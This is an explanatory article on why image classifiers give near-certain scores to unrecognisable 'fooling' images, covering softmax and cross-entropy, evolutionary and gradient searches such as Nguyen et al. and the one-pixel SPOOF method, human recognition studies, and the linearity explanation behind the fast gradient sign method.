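# Why image classifiers become confident about absurd images when their score is pushed too far

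## What does an image classifier optimise, and why is that only a proxy?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, represented as a grid of numbers, and returns a score for each entry in a fixed list of categories such as "teapot", "school bus" or "tabby cat". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations. Their adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training on labelled examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. These networks do well on photographs that resemble their training examples, but they can also give near-certain scores to fooling images, which are pictures in which people cannot recognise the class. Training improves something narrower than the ability to recognise what is in a picture, which helps explain how one network can do both.

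The two main designs for image classifiers are the convolutional network and the vision transformer. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, so its early layers respond to local patterns such as edges wherever they occur. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. Both usually end in the same final calculation, so what follows applies to either.

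Three datasets recur in the research. MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. ImageNet is far larger, and the name usually refers to the subset used in an annual competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the subset's size since 2012 as 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test, across 1,000 classes. Each photograph has one label.

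### The goal, the training objective and the learned score

The goal is for the classifier to name what a picture shows. Russakovsky's team described the purpose of their competition in roughly those terms, as estimating the content of photographs so that people can search and annotate them. No one can write this goal as a formula, because it depends on what people would agree is in the picture.

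The training objective is a formula that measures how badly the network's outputs match the labels on a finite collection of images. A computer can calculate its value and lower it.

Training produces a learned score, a function usually written p(class | image) and read as "the probability of the class given the image". It returns a value for any grid of pixels, including grids that no camera has ever produced. The score is a learned proxy, meaning a number learned from data that stands in for what people want to know, here whether the image shows a dog or a teapot.

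### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

The last layer of the network produces one unbounded number for each class, the logit. If $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and there are $K$ classes, the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability, $\max_k p(k \mid x)$. We have to measure whether this confidence matches how often the classifier is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier as calibrated if the two match, so that about eighty of a hundred answers with confidence 0.8 are right.

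The usual training objective is cross-entropy. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and weights $\theta$, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

An image adds almost nothing to the training loss when the network gives its label a probability close to one, and the amount it adds grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The other classes affect the loss only through the softmax denominator.

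A classifier with three classes, dog, cat and teapot, might give a picture logits of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the resulting probabilities, then the effect of three changes to the logits. The last column is the cross-entropy for this one picture if its label is "dog".

| Change | Logits | Dog | Cat | Teapot | Loss if "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.408 |
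| All multiplied by five | 10, 5, 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | < 0.001 | 0.007 |
| All lowered by 100 | −98, −99, −100 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.408 |
| Cat and teapot lowered by four | 2, −3, −4 | 0.991 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.009 |

Multiplying the logits by five keeps the ranking the same but raises the confidence from two thirds to over 99 per cent. The loss then falls almost to zero if the label is "dog", but rises from 1.41 to 5.01 if it is "cat", so the loss penalises large logits as long as the network gets training images wrong. Once the network classifies nearly all of them correctly, that penalty mostly disappears and, as Guo's team observe, training can keep lowering the loss simply by raising the confidence.

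Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so lowering every logit by 100 leaves the class probabilities unchanged. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, use this freedom to treat $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ as a score for the image itself, an unnormalised stand-in for $\log p(\text{image})$, and train the network to make it one. One can compute the same quantity for an ordinary classifier, but ordinary training does not fit it to anything, because adding a constant to all of an image's logits does not change the cross-entropy. A standard classifier therefore learns how probable each class is given an image, but not how probable the image itself is.

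Softmax therefore ranks the listed classes against each other and cannot express "none of these". A picture of television static that produced the logits −98, −99 and −100 would be classified as a dog with exactly the same confidence as the first row. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, describe this as a closed set, because the network must pick a known class for every input. They report that only a small fraction of unknown inputs produce probabilities spread thinly enough for a confidence threshold to catch them. An extra "other" class covers what its designers thought to collect, but nobody can collect examples of everything else. The competition version of ImageNet has no such class, so training on it never includes a case where the right answer is that no listed object is present.

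This is a consequence of the softmax formula, not of neural networks as such. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, trained networks on a separate yes-or-no question for each class, with the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ in place of softmax. Under that formula the logits 2, 1 and 0 give 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, which need not add up to one, and lowering all three logits by 100 brings every output close to zero, so the outputs can express "none of these". They made the change to cope with photographs that contain several objects, and it raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from 76.0 to 76.3 per cent over a normal training run. Accuracy on photographs does not show whether a network trained this way would actually give low scores to absurd images.

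### Where the objective and the goal come apart

A good reason to minimise cross-entropy is that its expected value is lowest if and only if the model's probabilities equal the true ones, a standard result that Guo and colleagues cite. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising it would therefore mean learning the true probabilities.

The result holds for an average over all the images a source would produce, but a training set is only a finite sample of them. A typical ImageNet network takes images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, and 1.28 million photographs cover very little of a space that size. The average also gives no weight to images the source never produces. Two networks could agree on every photograph ever taken and have the same expected loss but differ completely on static, and the objective would provide no basis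 for choosing between them.

Even on photographs, the "true" probability in that result is the probability of whatever label the makers of the dataset attached. For ImageNet, they searched for the name of a class on search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to say whether each picture contained the object. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that these workers never chose between labels and did not know what the other classes were. The paper calls benchmarks "only proxies" for the tasks that people care about. For the study, new annotators looked again at 10,000 of the validation images and chose among several candidate labels. They found objects from more than one class in 2,156 of the pictures, and for 650 of those, most annotators picked a main object other than the one in the label. A typical case is a photograph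 labelled "pickelhaube", the spiked German helmet, in which the uniform is more prominent than the helmet.

When several labels are valid for an image, networks predict the official one much more often than chance. Beyer's team measured this on photographs in the class "desktop computer", which nearly always show a monitor too, and usually a keyboard and a desk, each of which has its own class. A model that chose at random among the valid labels would agree with ImageNet on about 30 per cent of these photographs. Two of the best networks of the time reached 71.1 per cent. Presumably the pictures a search engine returns for "desktop computer" differ in small ways from those it returns for "monitor", and the networks had learned the difference. Learning it lowers the training loss and raises the benchmark score, but has little to do with recognising the objects in the photograph.

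Russakovsky's team, on the other hand, checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors, a precision of 99.7 per cent. The findings differ partly because the team counted a label as correct if the object was anywhere in the picture, whatever else was there. But some labels are wrong under any definition. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found actual tigers in the class "tiger cat", which is meant for striped domestic cats, and estimated with the help of another model that tigers make up nearly a quarter of its training images. The validation pictures for "canoe" are all of kayaks. A network that perfectly learns these classes as the objective defines them has learned categories that don't match their names.

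Better labels would narrow this part of the gap but would not help with static, because the collection contains no images of static to label.

### Two ways of pushing too far

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. It covers several mechanisms, and an image classifier has two measures that someone can turn into a target.

Training changes the weights to lower the loss. The computer works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights alters the loss fastest, and takes a small step downhill, over and over:

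$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. The pictures stay fixed and the network moves.

The other procedure keeps the network fixed and moves the picture. Starting from some image, it computes how the score of a chosen class $c$ would respond to a small change in each pixel, and adjusts the pixels so that the score goes up:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x z_c(x)$$

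Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compare training a classifier with searching for an image that gets a high score. Both use back-propagation to compute the gradient, but training changes the network's weights, while the search changes the image. They started from a blank image and maximised $z_c(x) - \lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$, where $z_c(x)$ is the score for class $c$ and the second term penalises extreme pixel values. This kind of search is usually called activation maximisation.

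Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit rather than the softmax probability because a search can raise the probability just by lowering the logits of other classes. In the last row of the table, "dog" goes from 0.665 to 0.991 without any increase in the dog logit, because "cat" and "teapot" are pushed down. When they tried maximising the probability, the results were less visually distinct. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) does define the search in terms of $\log p(c \mid x)$, again with a penalty on the size of the pixel values. The meaning of a high score therefore depends on which of the two the search maximises.

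Either procedure can over-optimise, which means raising a proxy, or lowering a loss, past the point where the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse. During training, engineers can guard against this by testing the network on validation photographs that played no part in setting the weights, and stopping when the results there no longer improve. This routine safeguard is only as good as those photographs and their labels. A search over images has no equivalent. Each step produces a picture that nobody has labelled, and the only number available is the score that the search is raising, so a person has to look at the result to find out whether it contains a dog.

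## What happens when an image is optimised for a classifier's confidence?

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a classifier would assign with high confidence to each of the thousand ImageNet classes. They had hoped for recognisable images, but most of the results looked like television static or abstract patterns. Much of the later work on absurd images with high scores goes back to this experiment.

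Their main network was AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. The top label from their copy was wrong for 42.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs. They also used LeNet, a much smaller network that misclassifies 0.94 per cent of MNIST digits. They made images by evolving raw pixels, by evolving small functions that draw patterns, and by following the gradient. All three methods raise the softmax probability of a chosen class, but they differ in how they generate changes to the image.

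### Evolution on raw pixels

An evolutionary algorithm searches by trial and error. It makes random changes to the candidates it has and keeps the changed copies that score better. It needs only the probabilities that the classifier returns, so it also works for someone who cannot see the network's weights. Nguyen and colleagues used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which works on all classes at once by storing the best image so far for each of them. It repeats four steps:

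1. Pick one of the stored images at random and copy it.
2. Make random changes to the copy.
3. Run the classifier on the copy and note its probability for every class.
4. For each class where the copy beats the stored image, store the copy instead.

A changed copy of the best "lizard" can therefore become the best "snake", even if it makes a worse lizard than the original.

For AlexNet, each image was a grid of 256 × 256 pixels with three numbers per pixel, and the first images were random noise. The algorithm initially changed each number with a probability of 10 per cent, and halved that probability every 1,000 generations. To score an image, Nguyen and colleagues averaged AlexNet's confidence over ten crops, some mirrored.

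In fewer than 50 generations, every search run on MNIST had produced an image for each digit that LeNet classified with at least 99.99 per cent confidence, and the images looked nothing like handwriting. AlexNet was harder to fool, with a median confidence across the thousand classes of only 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations. For 45 classes, though, the search produced static that AlexNet classified with at least 99 per cent confidence.

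The low median may be due as much to the search as to the network. An image of this size has 196,608 numbers, and at first a copy differed from its parent in nearly 20,000 of them. After the mutation rate had been halved fifteen times, the average copy differed in fewer than one, so for the last quarter of the run the algorithm was barely changing images that were still far from fooling AlexNet.

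### Evolution on patterns

Nguyen and colleagues then ran the same search on images that a small function draws. A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, takes the position (x, y) of a pixel and returns its colour, and running it for every position gives the whole picture. Its nodes apply simple functions such as a sine, a sigmoid or a bell curve. A very small CPPN for greyscale pictures might compute the brightness as

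$$b(x,y) = \sigma\left(w_1 e^{-x^2} + w_2 \sin(ky)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The bell curve $e^{-x^2}$ has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so the left half of the picture mirrors the right half, and the sine adds stripes that repeat from top to bottom. Evolution changes the function rather than the pixels: it adjusts the weights, adds nodes and connects them differently. One small change can alter the whole picture.

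There was good reason to expect this method to produce recognisable pictures. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had bred CPPN pictures by selecting the ones they liked, and some of the results clearly looked like familiar things. AlexNet's top label for these pictures was often related to the name their breeders had given them. CPPNs can therefore draw images that both people and AlexNet recognise, and a search guided by AlexNet's confidence could have produced such images.

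Nguyen and colleagues judged that people would not name the right class for most of the images the search produced without a hint. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence was 88.11 per cent, and many images scored 99.99 per cent or more. They also measured AlexNet's confidence on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, where the median was 60.3 per cent overall, 86.7 per cent when the network was right and 33.7 per cent when it was wrong. A typical image from the search thus got about the same confidence as a photograph that AlexNet classified correctly.

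The search did worst on the many classes of dogs and cats. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is that AlexNet was trained on far more pictures of these animals than of, say, cars, which may have made it harder to fool. The other is that softmax divides a fixed total of probability among the classes. An image that scores high as a Japanese spaniel probably also scores high as a Blenheim spaniel, and each class then reduces the other's probability. If so, confidence may have been low because several breeds scored about equally high, not because the network treated the images as meaningless.

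Many of the patterns contain features of their class. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. The search tends to add little else, because only features that separate the class from the other 999 raise the score.

Many of the images also repeat one element. CPPNs tend to produce repetition anyway, so to test whether it affected the score, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and ran AlexNet again. Confidence dropped in many of the images, though usually not by much. The extra copies had therefore been raising the score, even where a real object would have only one or two of that part. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such networks tend to learn local parts rather than an object's overall structure. They give examples rather than a count, so we don't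 know how much of the confidence usually depends on repetition.

### Following the gradient

The third method, activation maximisation, is older than the experiment. Nguyen and colleagues trace it to Erhan and colleagues, who used it in 2009 to visualise what the higher layers of a network respond to, and to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman. Simonyan's team wanted pictures with recognisable features and did not report how confident the network was about them.

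Nguyen and colleagues reran the search with some changes to measure AlexNet's confidence in the resulting images. They started from the average of all ImageNet images, added a tiny amount of noise, and followed the gradient of the softmax probability, rather than the logit that Simonyan's team had used, until the confidence reached 99.99 per cent. The images they show for twenty classes are mostly unrecognisable, and look different from both the static and the CPPN patterns. Adding penalties on the image made the pictures easier to recognise and lowered the confidence a little.

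A gradient search needs access to the network's weights, but a single calculation gives the direction in which to change each pixel, whereas an evolutionary search relies on random changes. All three methods produced unrecognisable images, so the images are unlikely to be a side effect of any one method.

### Do the images fool other networks?

A fooling image could work because of a quirk in one network's weights or because of something that networks generally learn from ImageNet. To test which, Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images for one network and ran another network on them. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports the results.

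Images optimised for one ImageNet network were also shown to a second, which had the same architecture but different random starting weights. The two networks gave the same top label to 64.4 per cent of the images, where random guessing among a thousand classes would give 0.1 per cent, but both were at least 99 per cent confident in a shared label for only 6.1 per cent. When the labels matched, the network the images were optimised for was the more confident one in 96.6 per cent of cases.

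Networks with different architectures agreed less, though still far more than chance. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7 per cent of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3 per cent of those evolved for AlexNet. These figures suggest that the search finds cues that many networks share, but that much of the very high confidence comes from details of the particular network used in the search.

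If these images exploit accidents in a single network, averaging several networks should help, because an accident in one would no longer be enough to produce a high score. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by using the mean confidence of three architectures as the score. Averaging made the search harder, but after 4,000 generations the median score was still 65.2 per cent, and for 231 of the thousand classes the search had found an image that scored 90 per cent or more. The team also tried retraining networks on images that had fooled them, with mixed results.

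### One pixel at a time from a black canvas

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and added ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network from 2015, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from 2020. With the original settings, AlexNet's median confidence was 90.81 per cent with CPPNs and 25.89 per cent with raw pixels, close to the figures from 2014.

Gupta and colleagues then raised the number of tries per class to 50,000 for both searches, from about 2,000 for CPPNs and 8,000 for raw pixels in the original settings. AlexNet's median confidence on the raw-pixel images rose from 25.89 to 99.91 per cent, so it had seemed resistant to static only because the 2014 search was too small.

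Their own method, which gives the paper its name, is simpler than either kind of evolution. It keeps a single image per class and starts from a black canvas. At each try it picks one pixel and one of its three colour channels at random, and replaces the value there with a random number between 0 and 1. If $x$ is the current image, $x'$ the changed one and $c$ the chosen class, the change stays only if

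$$p(c \mid x') > p(c \mid x)$$

If a change lowers the score, the search restores the old value, even if the change might have led to something better later. It doesn't look ahead or use a gradient. The table gives each method's median confidence over the thousand classes, in per cent. The last row gives the mean for the one-pixel search.

| Search | Tries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
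|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPNs, original budget | 2,000 | 90.81 | 51.62 | 79.48 |
| CPPNs, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.15 | 81.82 | 92.41 |
| Raw pixels, original budget | 8,000 | 25.89 | 28.67 | 95.08 |
| Raw pixels, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.91 | 79.51 | 99.49 |
| One pixel at a time | 50,000 | 96.85 | 98.02 | 99.61 |
| One pixel at a time (mean) | 50,000 | 75.42 | 79.53 | 99.41 |

On ResNet-50, the one-pixel search reached a median confidence of 98.0 per cent after changing 1.25 per cent of the pixels. On ViT-B/16 it reached 99.6 per cent with 3.62 per cent of the pixels changed, and on AlexNet 96.9 per cent with 2.35 per cent. The images are black squares with scattered coloured dots. An earlier method for making such sparse images had worked on small datasets but failed on ImageNet. The one-pixel search was also faster than CPPNs, taking 35 minutes for all thousand classes on ResNet-50,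 against 75 hours for CPPNs with the same number of tries.

The medians make the two convolutional networks look a little easier to fool than they are. On ResNet-50 the mean confidence is 79.5 per cent, far below the median, so the search did badly on a sizeable minority of classes. On AlexNet the search failed for about one class in nine. Only ViT-B/16 gave high confidence to images for nearly every class. The search fooled it for every class, and half of the classes had passed 95 per cent confidence after 13,700 tries.

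Gupta and colleagues stress this vulnerability of the transformer. The newest of the three networks was clearly not the safest, but three are too few to show that the transformer's design is the cause, because they also differ in size and training.

The search still reached high confidence from a white canvas, but took longer. It did worst starting from random noise, perhaps because changing one pixel has less effect on an image where every pixel already varies.

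### Tests on newer networks

All three networks are standard research models that anyone can download. None is close to the strongest vision systems of 2026, although Gupta and colleagues call ViT-B/16 arguably the current state of the art.

In the follow-up *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), the same three researchers and one new co-author ran nearly the same pixel search on two image encoders, OpenCLIP and DINOv3. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding, instead of a probability for each class. OpenCLIP also embeds text, and is trained to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings. DINOv3 is trained on images alone. Search engines and filters often use such embeddings to decide what an image shows. They compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

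For OpenCLIP, the target was the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a [class name]", using the name of an ImageNet class. The search started from a white canvas and kept a change only if it brought the image closer to the target. After 50,000 tries, it had changed 0.29 per cent of the colour values on average. For 94.1 per cent of the targets, the nearly blank image was closer to the intended class than to any of the other 999. For DINOv3, which does not process text, the target was the average embedding of fifty photographs of the class. The search changed 0.61 per cent of the values, and the image was closest to the intended class in 85.8 per cent of cases.

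These are similarities and ranks, not confidences, so we can't compare them directly with the figures for ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16. They are more telling in one respect, because this search used only the similarity to the target and so could not raise its score by pushing the other classes down, as a search on the softmax probability can. Even so, the average similarity on OpenCLIP rose from 0.18 for the blank canvas to 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the same classes. A white square with a few dots had a higher similarity to "a photo of an Irish water spaniel" than photographs of the breed did. On DINOv3, the mean stayed slightly below that of photographs, and the median was slightly above.

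Gupta, Pandya and colleagues tested whether the dots form a very faint picture of the object by gradually blending each optimised image into a photograph of its class. If both contained the same thing, the similarity should have stayed high throughout. In many cases it fell sharply in the middle, below its value at either end, and recovered only near the pure photograph. The dots also transferred poorly from one encoder to the other.

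Neither study includes the large multimodal models that companies now sell, which take images and text as input and answer in sentences. It is still unknown how easily this kind of search would fool them.

### How unrecognisable are the images?

Nguyen and colleagues described their images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" but did not test this on people. Zhou and Firestone tested it in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). They took 48 of the CPPN images and eight of the static ones, told participants that a machine had given surprising answers for them, and asked participants to guess the machine's answers. They recruited 200 participants online for each experiment and excluded those who did not finish or clicked through too fast.

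In the simplest version, participants saw one CPPN image at a time with two labels, one from AlexNet and one from another image in the set. They chose AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. A participant could do this just by noticing that a golden blob is the colour of a bagel and not of a pinwheel, so Zhou and Firestone ran a harder version with the network's first and second choices, which for the golden blob were "bagel" and "pretzel". In another version participants chose from all 48 labels at once, and in a variant of it they were asked only "What is this?". For the static, participants saw all eight images together with one label and five photographs of the class, and picked the image that fitted best. In every version, a large majority of participants did better than chance.

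Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and objected to the way of counting. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average. A participant with two matches therefore counted as agreeing with the network, just like someone with 48. By this method, they calculated, about 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would agree with the network too. They worked out instead for what share of the images the average participant chose the network's label:

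| Images and task | Participants above chance (Zhou and Firestone) | Average agreement (Dujmović and colleagues) | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, two labels | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| CPPN, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| CPPN, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| CPPN, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, pick one of eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

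Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. Zhou and Firestone show that people's guesses are better than chance, and the reanalysis confirms this. The reanalysis also shows that in the two versions with 48 labels, people chose a different label from the network about nine times out of ten. None of the 335 participants in those versions matched the network on even half of the images.

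The agreement also came from a minority of the images. In the 48-label version, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48. A few images had very high agreement because they show the object. The "chain-link fence", for instance, looks like a chain-link fence, and AlexNet labels it correctly. Images with intermediate agreement had a colour or shape that fits the class but also fits several others.

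Dujmović and colleagues ran five experiments to see what the remaining agreement depends on. In the first, 200 people labelled ten of the CPPN images, choosing from four labels for each. For half of the participants, the three wrong labels were drawn at random from the set, and agreement was 49.8 per cent. For the other half, the researchers chose wrong labels that shared some visible feature with the image. For example, an orange curve that AlexNet classified as a volcano came with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement fell to 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. AlexNet chose from 1,000 labels, including these four, and still gave "volcano" more than 99 per cent.

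Replacing the images had as large an effect as replacing the labels. Nguyen's team had produced five images per class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked a separate group of people which of the five looked most and least like the class. People's agreement with the network was well above chance for the best image of each class but below chance for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. Even for classes such as "computer keyboard", one image seemed to show that people and the network rely on the same features, but another image with the same score did not.

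The researchers also made new static images by following the gradient until one of two networks, AlexNet or ResNet-18, was more than 99 per cent confident. Participants saw three of these images next to photographs of a class and had to pick the one that belonged to that class. They did no better than guessing, either overall or on any single image. The result was the same for the static that fooled LeNet.

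The last experiment used twenty CPPN images that at least nine out of ten different networks had put in the same class. People found these images no easier, though they should have if the images contained something that any good recogniser would pick up. They agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, and less often than chance when the labels were similar. The below-chance result is partly due to the design. The researchers chose the similar labels using twenty people's written descriptions of what the images looked like, so the wrong answers included what people were most likely to see. They had also removed images that actually showed the class. Still, the networks agreed with each other on these images more than 90 per cent of the time, and with people only about 10 per cent of the time.

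The two teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zhou and Firestone say that their participants probably did not truly recognise most of the images and would have struggled without a list of labels. They argue that the comparison with the network is only fair if people also get a list, because the network has to choose from one. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one, but a classifier has no way to express that difference. This is a good explanation of why the network labels a golden blob "bagel", but not of why it does so with 99 per cent confidence. For most of the images, the people who chose from all 48 labels spread their answers fairly evenly, as one would expect when several labels fit about equally well.

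If "unrecognisable" means that people could not name the class unaided, it is therefore too strong for some of the CPPN images and about right for most. It fits the static produced using gradients best. Gupta and colleagues did not show their black canvases to participants, but people probably would not recognise anything in a few scattered dots.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, avoided the problem of the forced choice by giving people a "cannot tell" button. He started with ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10 and used a search that changed each one by at least a set amount while keeping the network's loss on the correct label low. The network, a ResNet-18, still gave the correct label with close to 100 per cent confidence, however much the picture had changed. Five people named 85 per cent of the unchanged pictures correctly. At the largest change, they named 8 per cent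 correctly and pressed "cannot tell" 83 per cent of the time.

This was a small pilot. The 8 per cent is one correct answer out of twelve, and the confidence interval reaches 25 per cent. But Borji also tested a second network, VGG-11, which was not used to make the images. It classified 48.5 per cent of the most heavily changed pictures correctly, compared with 14.5 per cent when he added the same amount of random noise instead. The pictures evidently still contained something that another network could use but these five people could not see.

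## Why is the classifier so confident far from anything it has seen?

Softmax has to divide a total of one among the listed classes, but it could divide it evenly. A sensible response to static from a network with a thousand classes would be to give each class 0.1 per cent. Yet the searches described above found images where one class gets more than 99 per cent. Researchers have offered three explanations: the classifier has no estimate of how probable an image is, tiny changes add up over many pixels, and the functions that common networks compute become more extreme with distance. All three could be true, but they cover different cases, and some have much better evidence than others.

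### No estimate of how probable the image is

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a class $c$ for an image $x$ as

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,p(c)}{\sum_j p(x \mid j)\,p(j)}$$

where $p(x \mid c)$ is the probability of that exact image among pictures of the class. Only the ratios between classes affect the result. Suppose dogs and teapots are equally common, and a patch of static has a probability of $10^{-1000}$ among pictures of teapots and $10^{-1003}$ among pictures of dogs. The rule then gives "teapot" 99.9 per cent, although the static is practically impossible under either class.

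The same thing happens with a single measurement. Suppose its values for dogs follow a bell curve around 1 and its values for cats follow a bell curve around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If dogs and cats are equally common, the exact probability of "dog" is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$. This is 0.88 at $x = 1$, where dogs are most common, and within a few billionths of certainty at $x = 10$, where the density of dogs is about $10^{-18}$. Even a classifier that had learned the true probabilities would therefore be most certain about values it would almost never receive. Its probability would be correct if the input were known to be a dog or a cat, but an input so far out is probably neither.

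Generative models learn $p(x)$ or $p(x \mid c)$, while discriminative models learn $p(c \mid x)$ directly. Standard classifiers are discriminative, so they divide the whole space of possible images among the classes, including the parts that contain no data. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) studied the regions where classifiers are highly confident by cutting random slices of different dimensions through the space of images and checking whether they met such a region. More accurate and more robust networks had higher-dimensional confident regions, so better training does not seem to confine high confidence to a lower-dimensional set of images.

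Generative models can be fooled too, so the missing estimate of $p(x)$ is probably not the whole problem. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested a generative model that misclassified only 0.88 per cent of MNIST digits. It misclassified 97.5 per cent of adversarial examples, which are normal images changed slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. They allow that some other form of generative training might help. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that autoregressive models, which predict an image piece by piece, can assign a higher likelihood to abnormal images than to normal ones. A learned $p(x)$ is also a proxy, and it can be wrong about images unlike its training data.

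A network that doesn't estimate $p(x)$ can have high or low confidence on static, depending on what kind of function it computes.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed that neural networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions. In the simplest classifier, a logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

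To raise it as much as possible without changing any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, one adds $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts $\varepsilon$ wherever it is negative. Every pixel then pushes the logit up. If the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, is $m$, the logit rises by

$$\varepsilon \times m \times n$$

An ImageNet picture of the usual size has $n = 150{,}528$ numbers. A digital photograph normally stores each number as one of 256 levels, so the smallest possible change is $\varepsilon = 1/255$ of the full range, which nobody would notice. With an average weight of $m = 0.01$, the logit rises by about 5.9. In a two-class problem, that can raise the probability of a class from 0.12 to 0.98.

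Random changes of the same size have almost no effect, because about half push the logit up and half push it down. If all the weights had size 0.01, the net change in the logit would typically be about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller. This is why a network can withstand ordinary noise on a photograph and still fail when someone calculates the noise from its weights.

In a deep network there is no single list of weights to follow, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient instead. Their fast gradient sign method changes an image in one step:

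$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L\right)$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss for the correct label, so the step makes that label less probable. On MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, people can still read the digits after a step with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4 per cent of the changed images with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Softmax regression, a single linear layer followed by softmax, misclassified 99.9 per cent with an average confidence of 79.3 per cent.

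A step based on one gradient should work well only if the network is roughly linear near the image. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers deliberately make networks this way because nearly linear functions are easier to train. The most common building block, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, outputs $\max(0, t)$ for an input $t$, so its graph consists of two straight pieces.

The linear account also predicts that an absurd image should only have to be far from the data to get high confidence, because a linear score keeps growing as an input moves away in a given direction. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with 10,000 noise images for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, drawing every value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 0.5.

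| Classifier | Training data | Errors on noise | Mean confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with separate sigmoids | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Using separate sigmoids as the output layer, as Beyer's team did for ImageNet, lowered the error rate, but the network still classified two thirds of the noise images as digits. Softmax regression also failed on most of them, so the problem does not require a deep network. However, linearity alone does not explain why the maxout network did much worse.

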